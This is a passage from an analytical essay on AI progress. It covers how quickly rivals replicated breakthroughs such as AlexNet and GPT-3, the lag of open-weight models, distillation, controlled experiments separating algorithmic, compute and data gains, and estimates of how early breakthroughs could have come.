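Cheaper breakthroughs were not consistently matched sooner than expensive ones, because one rich and interested competitor is enough to make the lag short. The first match took 13 months for AlexNet, the cheapest breakthrough, and seven months for GPT-3.

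The number and kind of followers fit the prediction better. Within about a year, individuals had beaten AlexNet and two people had copied GPT-2, whereas GPT-3's early followers were companies and well-funded partnerships. An open release also took longest for AlphaGo and GPT-3, at 27 and 23 months, followed by AlexNet at 12 months. AlphaGo Zero is an exception only because Facebook was willing to use 2,000 GPUs and then release the result openly.

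There are other possible reasons for a short lag:

- **Published details and code.** These helped, but not by much in the case of GPT-3. Rethink Priorities estimates that publishing all the settings of a training run saves a follower about 8% of the compute. Having no open training software to build on delayed EleutherAI by perhaps two months and Meta by two weeks, which is little compared with 23 months.
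- **Staff moves.** Several of GPT-3's designers left to found Anthropic. One reader of Cottier's study guessed that Anthropic had matched GPT-3 internally by mid-2021, when the company was about six months old. That would be a quick repetition, but hardly an independent one.
- **Work already under way.** Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after October 2019, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Part of Gopher's lag therefore ran before GPT-3 appeared, as with Systran and Microsoft in translation.

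Parallel work is compatible with the overhang model, since several groups might notice the same unused resource at about the same time. But steady progress would also produce it, with many groups close together and one slightly ahead. Of the cases here, I would give most weight to AlexNet, because previously unsuccessful teams changed methods and overtook the leader at the next contest.

### Reasoning models and the gap since 2023

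In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 four months later, less than seven weeks after the full version of o1. R1 did about as well as o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, and anyone could download it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

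Matching o1 on tests did not make R1 equally useful. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely too strong, but they contrast R1 with two open models of 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which they think can do many of the programming tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. If they are right, open reasoning models took four months to match o1's scores and well over a year to become serious tools for business.

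Epoch AI now uses an index that combines many benchmarks to measure how far the best open-weight model lags behind the leading model. For each day, it finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months from January to May 2026, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

To allow for uncertainty, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. The test is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of those recalculations. If its best-estimate score has to be higher, the average lag grows to six months. The lag also depends on which models are compared. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above the eight-month-old GPT-5 (150.0) but below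 the five-month-old Gemini 3 Pro (153.5).

Even six months may understate the gap. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, probably because their developers concentrate on the public ones, and that companies don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models?* compares the dates on which open and closed models first reached a series of scores on each benchmark, and concludes that the gap is probably even larger on real-world tasks. The gap also varies by skill. In October 2026, the best open model was six to seven months behind in hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

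### Learning from a rival's answers

A newer way to catch up is *distillation*, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained a model from the Chinese company Alibaba on these examples.

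Learning from a teacher model's answers takes a student model much less searching than learning by trial and error. A student that solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts needs about that many to find one correct solution to learn from. A teacher that is right half the time provides one in about two attempts, and developers can reuse that solution to train every later model.

Training on the leader's outputs shortens the lag even when there is no stock of unused compute or data. o1's answers were not available until OpenAI had paid to train o1. The follower benefits from that recent spending, so a quick match is not evidence of whether the original breakthrough used up accumulated resources. Something similar happened earlier in Go. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* notes that Leela Zero sometimes trained on data from ELF OpenGo's stronger networks, which probably made it learn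 faster than it would have alone.

Epoch AI weakly estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold. Developers can distil R1 with only about 4 billion tokens, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But small distilled models perform much worse than the original. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do well on popular benchmarks and worse elsewhere, and developers still need large-scale trial and error to make a model reason well in many different settings.

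The United States and China dispute how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. In September 2026, American authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers this the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At a meeting in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors.

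A rough calculation suggests that distillation could matter a great deal without being the whole explanation. Epoch AI describes many Chinese and open-model developers as having about a tenth of the leaders' compute. If the training compute of leading models grows fivefold a year, a tenfold disadvantage is equivalent to

log 10 / log 5 ≈ 1.4 years

or about 17 months. If distillation made the followers four times as efficient, the remaining disadvantage would be 2.5-fold, or about seven months. That is close to the measured gap, but "four times" is only one reading of "several-fold", and the calculation ignores everything the followers learn from published research or invent themselves. Epoch AI considers distillation the most convincing explanation for how developers with less compute keep up, but doubts that it can make up for a tenfold difference.

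Leading companies can also lengthen the lag by keeping their strongest models to themselves or offering them only to chosen customers.

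## Experiments that separate the effects of method, compute and data

GPT-3 had more parameters than GPT-2, used more compute and learned from more varied text. AlexNet combined a larger network, faster chips and a dataset only a few years old. When method, compute and data all change together, we can't tell from the results how much each one contributed. An experiment can hold two fixed and vary the third, as Koehn and Knowles did with the amount of translated text and DeepMind did with AlphaGo's hardware.

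### Why records of past models are not enough

Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) also tried to separate the causes statistically, by fitting a formula to hundreds of published language models. They estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Their formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in any given year.

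Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) objects that laboratories differ, and that they choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small tests. If the laboratories with the best methods also collect the most data, the formula attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If a good method lets a laboratory lead with little data, the formula overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year came out as 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5 between method quality and data, and as 93% with a correlation of −0.5. A first rough check suggested that Ho and colleagues' rate could be nine times too high. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on the original estimate, calls Whitfill's objection "potentially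 quite a devastating rebuttal".

Estimates of progress also depend on the accuracy that researchers pick as the target. According to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), this choice could change one well-known estimate for image recognition about tenfold. Older methods can reach an easy target with some extra compute, so newer methods look only slightly better. Older methods may never reach a hard target, and then the new method gets nearly all the credit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated progress directly from released models, but had too few of them, over too narrow a range of compute, to check whether the gains depended on scale.

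### Newer language models at older scales

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained old and new language model designs on the same web text with varying amounts of compute. They measured the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss. If the old method needs 10¹⁷ operations and the new one needs 10¹⁶, the gain is ten.

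The researchers first changed one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The largest efficiency gain was a factor of 1.87, from a different way of keeping the numbers inside the network in a steady range. The gains also didn't multiply. Based on the separate tests, undoing four of the changes made since 2017 should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but undoing all four together reduced it by a factor of only 1.33.

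The transformer itself was different. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with an LSTM, a recurrent network of the kind that language researchers used before 2017. They trained each design at more than ten sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformer, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. The results fit these curves, where *C* is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can get below:

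LSTM: loss − 1.9 ∝ *C*^(−0.067)

transformer: loss − 1.9 ∝ *C*^(−0.093)

Ten times the compute therefore removes 14% of the LSTM's avoidable loss and 19% of the transformer's. The transformer's compute-equivalent gain roughly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold:

| Where the designs are compared | Transformer's gain over the LSTM |
| --- | --- |
| Loss of 5.3, which the transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP | 7.9 |
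| Loss of 4.4 | 29 |
| Compute typical of 2017 (extrapolated) | 77 |
| Compute typical of 2023, for an early transformer (extrapolated) | 352 |

An early transformer and a modern one had almost the same scaling exponent (0.089 and 0.093), so later changes to the design hardly affected how it scales.

Extending the curves to 2023 budgets of about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gives a total gain of 3,360-fold, the product of three factors. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes 352, the small improvements 2.6, and a change in how developers divide compute between parameters and text 3.7. In 2022 researchers found that extra compute should go equally to both, not mostly to parameters as OpenAI had recommended in 2020. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this last factor from published formulas and did not test it. The gains from transformers and from the new division depend on the amount of compute,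 and together they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the improvements together would give only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives in ten years.

The 88% figure is more robust than the 3,360 figure. Epoch AI objects that the result involves "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Even if the curves still matched the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be 485 if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller, and 35,860 if it were 25% larger.

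The LSTM also differed from a historical one. It had a modern optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) and plentiful web text, and Gundlach and colleagues switched off its dropout, which in one test lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. An LSTM built in 2012 would probably have done worse, so the real gain may have been larger. But researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

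### Two kinds of advance

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, proposed the distinction between compute-dependent advances and compute-independent ones, which give a similar gain at low and high compute. They classified seven advances, estimated each one's gain from published results, and tested five of them on small versions of GPT-2:

| Advance | What it does | Compute-dependent? | Gain from published results | Measured gain, 50 million parameters | Measured gain, 110 million parameters |
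| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | Replaces recurrence with attention | Yes | 20 to 50 | – | – |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only some parameters for each token | Yes | 7 to 11 | – | – |
| Sparse attention | Compares each token with only some earlier ones | Yes | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Saves memory when the model runs | Yes | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary embeddings | Encode the distance between tokens | No | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
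| Layer normalisation | Keeps internal values in a steady range | No | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Moves data within the chip more efficiently | No | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

A gain below 1 means that the change made training less efficient. Sparse attention and multi-query attention made training less efficient in the smaller model, and their measured gains in the larger model were just below 1. The gains for the larger model look slightly too low, because both methods ended with a lower loss than the unmodified model, which means a gain of at least 1 under Sanderson and colleagues' formula. Correcting this would strengthen their case.

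The evidence is still thin. The two models differ in size by only about a factor of two, and each run stopped after 50,000 steps, a twelfth of full training. The supposedly independent advances also helped less in the larger model, where three of them combined gave a gain of 1.8, compared with 3.5 in the smaller one.

The figure of 20 to 50 for the transformer comes from comparing published translation systems, not from a controlled test. However, it is roughly similar to Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 77 for 2017, and the two groups reached their figures in quite different ways.

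Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts models give a constant gain of 2. However, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies that found larger gains, one of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. These figures are far apart, but both studies found that the gain grows with compute. If both are right about that, even more of the progress depended on scale than Gundlach and colleagues estimated.

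### A 1989 network with modern resources

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy retrained a network for reading handwritten digits that Yann LeCun's group had described in 1989. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training needed about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, roughly a seven-millionth of what AlexNet needed. The original run took three days on a workstation, and Karpathy's took 90 seconds on a laptop. The original images are lost, so he shrank similar ones from a later collection. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 in 1989.

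Karpathy then added modern techniques one after another, keeping the images and the size of the network the same. A new way of scoring the network's answers let it memorise the training images perfectly, but test errors rose to 87. A modern optimiser reduced them to 72. Randomly shifting the images by a pixel and making more passes through the data reduced them to 43. Adding dropout and AlexNet's rectified linear units reduced them to 32, though the rectified units made little difference on their own.

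He also gave the old and new methods about seven times as many images:

| | 7,291 images | 50,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1989 method | 82 errors | 54 errors |
| Modern techniques | 32 errors | 24 errors |

The modern techniques removed 61% of the errors with few images and 56% with many, so here the new method did not depend on having more data. That makes sense because shifted images and dropout help compensate for having too few examples. All the techniques would have worked in 1989, but training would have taken almost twelve days instead of three.

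More data would have been harder to use in 1989. Karpathy trained with the old method for 100 passes over the 50,000 images, about 30 times as much training as the original run, which would have taken three months on the original workstation.

Karpathy expected any further large gains to require a larger network, but he did not train one. He tried a vision transformer, a design that does very well on large image collections. His version was tiny, with about as many parameters and operations as the 1989 network, and he could not get it to match the old convolutional design.

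### The same model with different data

*Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that chips had become much more powerful and networks much larger since AlexNet, while the largest standard training set, ImageNet, still had about a million images. Google's software had labelled an internal collection of 300 million images using signals from web pages and users, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. The team trained the same 101-layer network on either ImageNet or the larger collection, then adapted it to various tasks.

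Using about 250 times as many images produced modest gains. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.5% to 79.2%, and the score on MS-COCO's test of locating objects rose from 34.3 to 36.7, or to 37.4 with both datasets. Scores rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of images as it increased from 10 million to 30, 100 and 300 million.

The gain from moving to the larger collection also depended on the network. Object detection improved by 1.87 points with a 50-layer network and by 3 points with a 152-layer one. An earlier group had trained older, smaller networks on 100 million Flickr photographs and found that performance levelled off, which Sun and colleagues thought was mainly because of the networks' size. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that every large study it surveyed ran into the same limit.

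Compute varied along with data in these experiments. Training on the 300 million images took two months on 50 GPUs and about seven times as many steps as training on ImageNet, and the larger subsets also got proportionally more steps. Part of the apparent gain from data must come from longer training. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) gives a cleaner comparison. It replaces the 300 million images with a newer collection of 3 billion, and the model was already better before it would have finished one pass through the smaller set. Neither training run had repeated an image by then, so the newer collection must have been better as well as bigger.

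CLIP allows a closer test, because outsiders could rebuild it with LAION's public data. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) used OpenAI's network designs and nearly the same training procedure. For the largest design trained on both datasets, the copy scored 75.2% on ImageNet, against 75.5% for the original. The copy was much better at finding the right picture for a caption (71.1% against 61.1% on MS-COCO). A tenfold increase in compute cut the ImageNet error by about 31% with OpenAI's data and 22% with LAION's, but picture-finding improved faster with LAION's data. Data can therefore change how fast performance improves with compute, just as a method can.

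Cherti and colleagues also varied the amounts of data and training separately, and their results show how either could look useless without enough of the other. Their smaller models did no better, or did worse, with 2 billion pairs than with 400 million until training increased from 13 billion examples or fewer (counting repeats) to 34 billion. A larger model gained almost nothing from the longer training with 400 million pairs, but gained clearly from it with 2 billion.

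In DataComp, a contest for designers of datasets, the organisers fix the model, the training code and the compute, and entrants choose the data. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, supplied 12.8 billion captioned images from Common Crawl as raw material. The results for one CLIP design, with the same compute each time, were:

| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
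| LAION-400M | 0.4 billion | 72.8% |
| LAION-5B, English part | 2.3 billion | 73.1% |
| OpenAI's private data | 0.4 billion | 75.5% |
| DataComp's best selection | 1.4 billion | 79.2% |

Training on almost six times as many LAION image-text pairs raised accuracy by 0.3 points, while better data selection raised it by about six. A model trained on the best selection also beat a larger model trained on LAION's data with nine times the compute, which scored 78.5%. But some of the filters that Gadre and colleagues tried rely on CLIP, as LAION's own filter did.

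For text, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined seven model designs with seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest collection gave a gain of 12.0 over the oldest, while the newest design gave 3.7. The gains mostly added up, with little sign that new designs needed new data. This is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' results because the comparison starts with GPT-2, after the switch to transformers.

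Patel and Han scored their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different texts are not comparable. Gundlach and colleagues relied on loss, which is a limitation here because better-chosen text can improve a model's answers without much change in how well it predicts ordinary web pages. But easy benchmarks have their own bias. One collection rich in code, patents and scientific papers scored badly, probably because the benchmarks hardly test those subjects. Careful selection may also help small models more than large ones. Most of the newer collections came from the same Common Crawl archive, so much of the "data" gain came from better ways of choosing among existing pages.

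### Weak at first, then sudden

An advance that depends on compute can look like a failure when someone first tries it. Sparse attention made the smaller GPT-2 worse, and the vision transformer performed worse than a design from 1989. *Scaling (Down) CLIP* (2024) found that the best network designs and training strategies for CLIP changed with the compute budget.

Forethought argues that an algorithm that would give a 3x gain if discovered today might give a 100x gain if discovered later, when developers use more compute. More compute also makes the discovery more likely, because a large gain is easier to notice. If nobody had yet thought of the transformer, even a clumsy version would now obviously beat an LSTM.

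Gundlach and colleagues' exponents suggest how big a jump the transformer would cause if it arrived late. On a logarithmic scale, the LSTM got 0.067/0.093, or 72%, of the transformer's improvement from each increase in compute. In the worked example at the start, this share was *u*, and ten idle years would produce a jump worth

(1 − 0.72) × 10 / 0.72 ≈ 3.9 years

of progress at the old rate. That is noticeable, but much smaller than if LSTMs had been unable to use the extra compute at all. The true figure is probably higher, because counting operations ignores how badly recurrent networks use a GPU's many processing units.

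These experiments support one part of the overhang model, that some methods depend on a large stock of compute or data. They can't show whether that stock was idle. A transformer gains as much from chips bought last month as from chips left unused for years. Higher spending paid for most of the growth in training compute after 2012, and a compute-dependent method can also produce a sudden advance when the compute comes from a larger budget.

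## Whether the breakthroughs could have come earlier

Counterfactual dating is the most direct way to estimate how long a resource stock lay idle. It means listing everything a breakthrough needed, working out when each item became available at a price researchers could pay, and taking the latest of those dates:

earliest possible date = the latest of (date of item 1, date of item 2, …)

The gap between the date the last ingredient became available and the date of the breakthrough is how long all the ingredients existed before someone combined them. The method itself doesn't count as an ingredient, because the question is what would have happened if someone had thought of it sooner.

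Long delays seem to be rare among older inventions. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports on a survey by the writer Brian Potter, who used the AI model Claude to check whether a wide range of inventions could have come earlier. He found that most could not have come much earlier. Powered flight, for example, needed a light, powerful engine. Such engines existed from about 1880, so the earliest feasible date was the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. A few inventions, such as the stethoscope and reinforced concrete, came much later than they could have.

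People can easily miss a requirement when they claim that something could have been invented earlier. *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, an essay on the blog The Roots of Progress, recommends ruling out every part and manufacturing process as the cause of the delay. Its author had described the first forerunner of the bicycle as made of wood with iron tyres, both ancient technologies, until someone pointed out that it reportedly had brass ball bearings. He is also not surprised when a product appears ten years or more after a key technology that enabled it.

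### Dating AlexNet

AlexNet took about 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, or five and a half days on two gaming cards. OpenAI got 4.7 × 10¹⁷ by counting operations and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ from the GPU time. Before 2012, the compute behind well-known AI results doubled about every two years. If the hardware that a fixed sum buys improved at the same rate, hardware from year *y* was slower than AlexNet's by a factor of

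2^((2012 − *y*)/2)

| Hardware from | Times slower | Two graphics cards | One CPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 1 | 5.5 days | 1.8 years |
| 2009 | 2.8 | 16 days | 5 years |
| 2005 | 11 | 2 months | 20 years |
| 2000 | 64 | 1 year | 116 years |

The CPU column assumes that a graphics card is 60 times faster than a CPU, as Cireşan's group measured for large networks. Before CUDA, the advantage was only three- or fourfold, so the run would have taken about three years on two cards in 2005, rather than two months. The figures for 2000 also depend heavily on the assumed rate at which computing became cheaper. If it had become ten times cheaper every four years, the run on two cards would have taken 15 years in 2000 and a month in 2009.

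Krizhevsky needed more than one run, and spent a year adjusting and retraining the network. In 2009, when each run would have taken 16 days, he could have completed about 23 in a year, compared with 66 in 2012. That would have been slow but workable. His laboratory also had some of the necessary skills by then. According to Understanding AI, Geoffrey Hinton's group used CUDA in 2009 to train a network to recognise speech, and Hinton told a thousand researchers to buy NVIDIA's cards.

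| What AlexNet needed | Available from |
| --- | --- |
| Convolutional networks trained from examples | 1989 |
| Mechanical Turk, for cheap labelling | about 2005 |
| CUDA | 2007 |
| Cards fast enough for a run in about two weeks | 2009 |
| ImageNet | 2009 |
| ImageNet's contest, with 1,000 categories | 2010 |

The earliest possible date is therefore 2009 or 2010, and the complete set lay idle for two or three years.

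Labelled photographs could probably have come sooner. Fei-Fei Li's estimate of 19 years of labelling was for 40,000 categories, and AlexNet won with 1,000. By the same formula, 1,000 categories would take

1,000 × 10,000 × 3 / 2 = 15 million seconds, or about 4,200 hours

In one summer, eight students could have labeled the part of ImageNet that AlexNet needed, if they could really keep up two images a second. Mechanical Turk was essential for the full ImageNet but perhaps not for that part, and someone could have built a smaller dataset by about 2005 using image search engines. AlexNet would still have had to wait until 2007 or 2008 for the hardware. Everything it needed would then have been available four or five years before it was built.

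AlexNet could probably have been trained first at some point between 2007 and 2010, with 2005 as an outside possibility for a richer laboratory. A hundred CPUs from 2005 could have trained it in two and a half months if they had shared the work perfectly, but neural networks were very difficult to divide that way. Even the seven years from 2005 to AlexNet's actual appearance in 2012 would be a short delay by the standards of other technologies.

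### AlphaGo and GPT-3

AlphaGo needed Monte Carlo tree search and large archives of expert games, both of which existed by 2006. It also needed deep convolutional networks that ran on GPUs and software for training on many machines, which suggest an earliest date of about 2012. By the two-year rule, AlphaGo's 1,450 GPU-days of training would have taken nearly three times as long on 2012 hardware, or 82 days instead of 29 on 50 GPUs. AlphaGo could therefore have come at most about three years earlier, and a team would have needed some of that time to build the program.

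It is harder to say how early *GPT-3* could have been trained. Common Crawl was distributing web text by 2011. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator* estimates that, with no limit on spending, the largest possible three-month training run on AlexNet's type of card would have used 10²⁶ FLOP. It would have required 16 million cards at a total price of about $5 billion. GPT-3 needed about 1/320 of that compute, so in proportion it would have taken 50,000 cards costing $15 million, before servers and networking. Google could have afforded this in 2012.

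However, training one network on thousands of chips became worthwhile only after 2016. The estimate for GPT-3 therefore depends more than any other here on what counts as a separate requirement. If the skill of training at that scale counts, the earliest date is about 2017 and the gap is three years. If a determined company could have developed that skill along with the model, the earliest date is 2012 and the gap is eight years.

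*GPT-2*, an essay on the blog Dynomight, considers whether GPT-2 could have been trained as early as 2005. By November of that year, IBM's BlueGene/L, a $290 million supercomputer at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, could do 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If GPT-2 took 10²¹ FLOP, BlueGene/L could have trained it in 41 days at full speed, or about four months at a more realistic third of that speed. One reader doubted that there was enough text in 2005. GPT-2's training data came from pages that Reddit users had recommended, and Reddit opened only that year.

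The essay attributes the delay to the fact that nobody knew how to improve language models, what a good one would cost or how useful it would be. Cheaper computing let researchers run more experiments, and good results attracted more people and money. By contrast, when the United States decided in 1961 to go to the Moon, it understood the problem well enough to plan how to get there. The uncertainty about language models makes the supercomputer a doubtful example of an idle stock of computing power, since its owners would have needed to know the result in advance to justify using it.

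These dates also depend on which version of the method is assumed. OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* reports that in 2017 the transformer beat the 2014 encoder-decoder system at English-to-French translation with 61 times less training compute. That saving equals about 12 years of hardware progress at one doubling every two years. In principle, a group that knew about transformers could have had enough compute to match the 2014 result in about 2002. Almost any breakthrough therefore looks overdue if the estimate assumes the best later method.

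### Did the algorithm or the data come last?

The physicist and computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross applied a simpler form of dating to six well-known advances in 2016. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* gives the years between each advance and the first publication of its main algorithm, and between the advance and the release of its main dataset:

| Advance | Years since the algorithm | Years since the dataset |
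| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue wins at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet recognises objects, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross concluded that datasets might have been the limiting factor. Useful algorithms may already be in the literature but lack the right data, in which case building datasets could speed up breakthroughs about tenfold.

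The averages depend heavily on the choice of dates. He dates each algorithm from its earliest precursor but each dataset from a recent version. GoogLeNet's 25 years go back to the earliest convolutional networks, although AlexNet had made them work on ImageNet only two years before. DeepMind had published its own version of the Atari algorithm in 2013. Watson's data is counted as one year old because it was last updated then, but Wikipedia had existed for ten years. Changing these three dates gives averages of 10.8 years for algorithms and 4.2 for datasets.

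His choice of cases matters too. The Atari dataset is a collection of games for testing programs, and no program could have matched people on that test before the test existed. Choosing only successes also leaves out datasets that are still waiting for an algorithm. Some later cases, with the dates chosen the opposite way, reverse the result:

| Advance | Years since the algorithm | Years since the data |
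| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo, 2015 | 9 (Monte Carlo tree search) | at least 9 (archives of expert games) |
| Google's neural translation, 2016 | 2 (attention) | 11 (Europarl) |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3 (transformer) | 9 (Common Crawl) |
| Codex, 2021 | 4 (transformer) | 13 (GitHub) |

In this table, the algorithms preceded the breakthroughs by four or five years on average, and the data by more than ten. These dates are no more objective than his. Neither table includes hardware, which may have arrived last in several cases. Deep Blue used 256 special chess chips to examine 200 million positions a second, and that speed very probably mattered more than a set of old games.

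Jack Morris made a related argument in his 2025 essay *There are no new ideas in AI*, reprinted by Freethink. He names four breakthroughs in language models and the source of data that each one opened up. Deep networks used ImageNet, transformers used the web, training on human feedback used people's judgements of good text, and reasoning models learn from "verifiers", such as calculators and compilers, which can check an answer. Morris argues that the underlying methods all existed by the 1990s and that, without AlexNet or the transformer, some other design would probably have learned from the same data.

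As evidence, Morris cites a group that spent about a year adjusting a different type of network until it roughly matched a transformer trained on the same data. But that group already knew from the transformer's results that the effort might pay off. Gundlach's team estimated that transformers had a 77-fold to 352-fold advantage over LSTMs. With training compute growing fivefold a year, this suggests that the same quality would have arrived about three or four years later without transformers. That supports Morris's view that progress would have continued, though the delay would have been as long as most of the gaps estimated here.

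Of Morris's four data sources, web text was available and unused, and compilers had existed for decades, but researchers commissioned ImageNet's labels and the human judgements. Morris expects Google to train models on YouTube once models are efficient enough or computers powerful enough. If he is right, a lack of compute is delaying use of the videos, and a breakthrough that used them would depend as much on hardware as on data.

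### What the lists leave out

Any list of what a breakthrough required is a summary made in hindsight. In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Karpathy asks what could have brought AlexNet forward by ten years and finds it hard to name any single thing. He gives most of the credit for AlexNet to thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, or built image search, Mechanical Turk and CUDA. He calls their work the "dark matter" of progress and the work of Krizhevsky's team the "final assembly".

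The calculation for AlexNet omits memory. The network filled two 3-gigabyte cards, but the GTX 280, released in 2008, had only 1 gigabyte. A team in 2009 might have needed either six cards and software to divide the network among them, or a smaller network. Accounting for an omitted requirement can only move the earliest possible date later, so such estimates tend to exaggerate how long resources went unused.

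Running a method on old hardware doesn't show that a breakthrough could have come earlier. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) describes a hobbyist who trained a transformer on a PDP-11, a 1970s minicomputer. The algorithm would have run at the time, but nobody could have trained a useful language model that way. The Roots of Progress makes the same distinction between a demonstration and an invention.

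Another objection concerns which methods we choose to date. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Neural networks were at a disadvantage for decades, partly because ordinary processors work in sequence and lose time moving data to and from memory. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers also used LISP and Prolog, which suited logical rules but made neural networks cumbersome to write.

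Some engineers built special hardware for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but unlike graphics cards, these chips had no consumer market to pay for new versions. Hooker's argument therefore supports the idea that AI benefited from hardware advances made outside the field, for gaming. It also implies that AlexNet might have come earlier if someone had financed neural chips for ten years. Estimates of the earliest possible date that consider only the hardware on sale at the time leave out this possibility.

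Now that chips are designed around neural networks, other ideas may be failing because they run poorly on those chips. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs. If a better idea than AlexNet's failed for this reason, it produced no breakthrough for us to put a date on. We know about the cases in which a method suited the accumulated hardware, so such a fit looks more common than it is.

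### Moravec's forecast that AI would wait for cheap hardware

The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that the price of computing would determine when AI advanced. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated that human-level performance would take 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). The largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS but cost tens of millions of dollars, and he thought nobody would devote one to imitating a person. He expected machines with humanlike performance to make economic sense in the 2020s, once their computing hardware cost about $1,000.

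AlexNet fits this prediction closely. Its two graphics cards had a combined peak of 3.2 × 10¹² operations per second, or about 3 million MIPS if one instruction counts as one operation. A few supercomputers were therefore fast enough to train AlexNet 14 years earlier, but nobody did so until a student could use cards that cost a few hundred dollars each. A commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang?* also cited AlexNet in 2020 as evidence that Moravec had been right. GPT-3 fits less well, because it needed about 500 GPU-years and OpenAI didn't wait for that much computing to cost $1,000.

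Moravec used the same idea to explain AI's slow start. General computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS because the number of research groups grew and they bought cheaper and cheaper machines. From 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his adviser, John McCarthy, instead thought existing computers were sufficient and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs.

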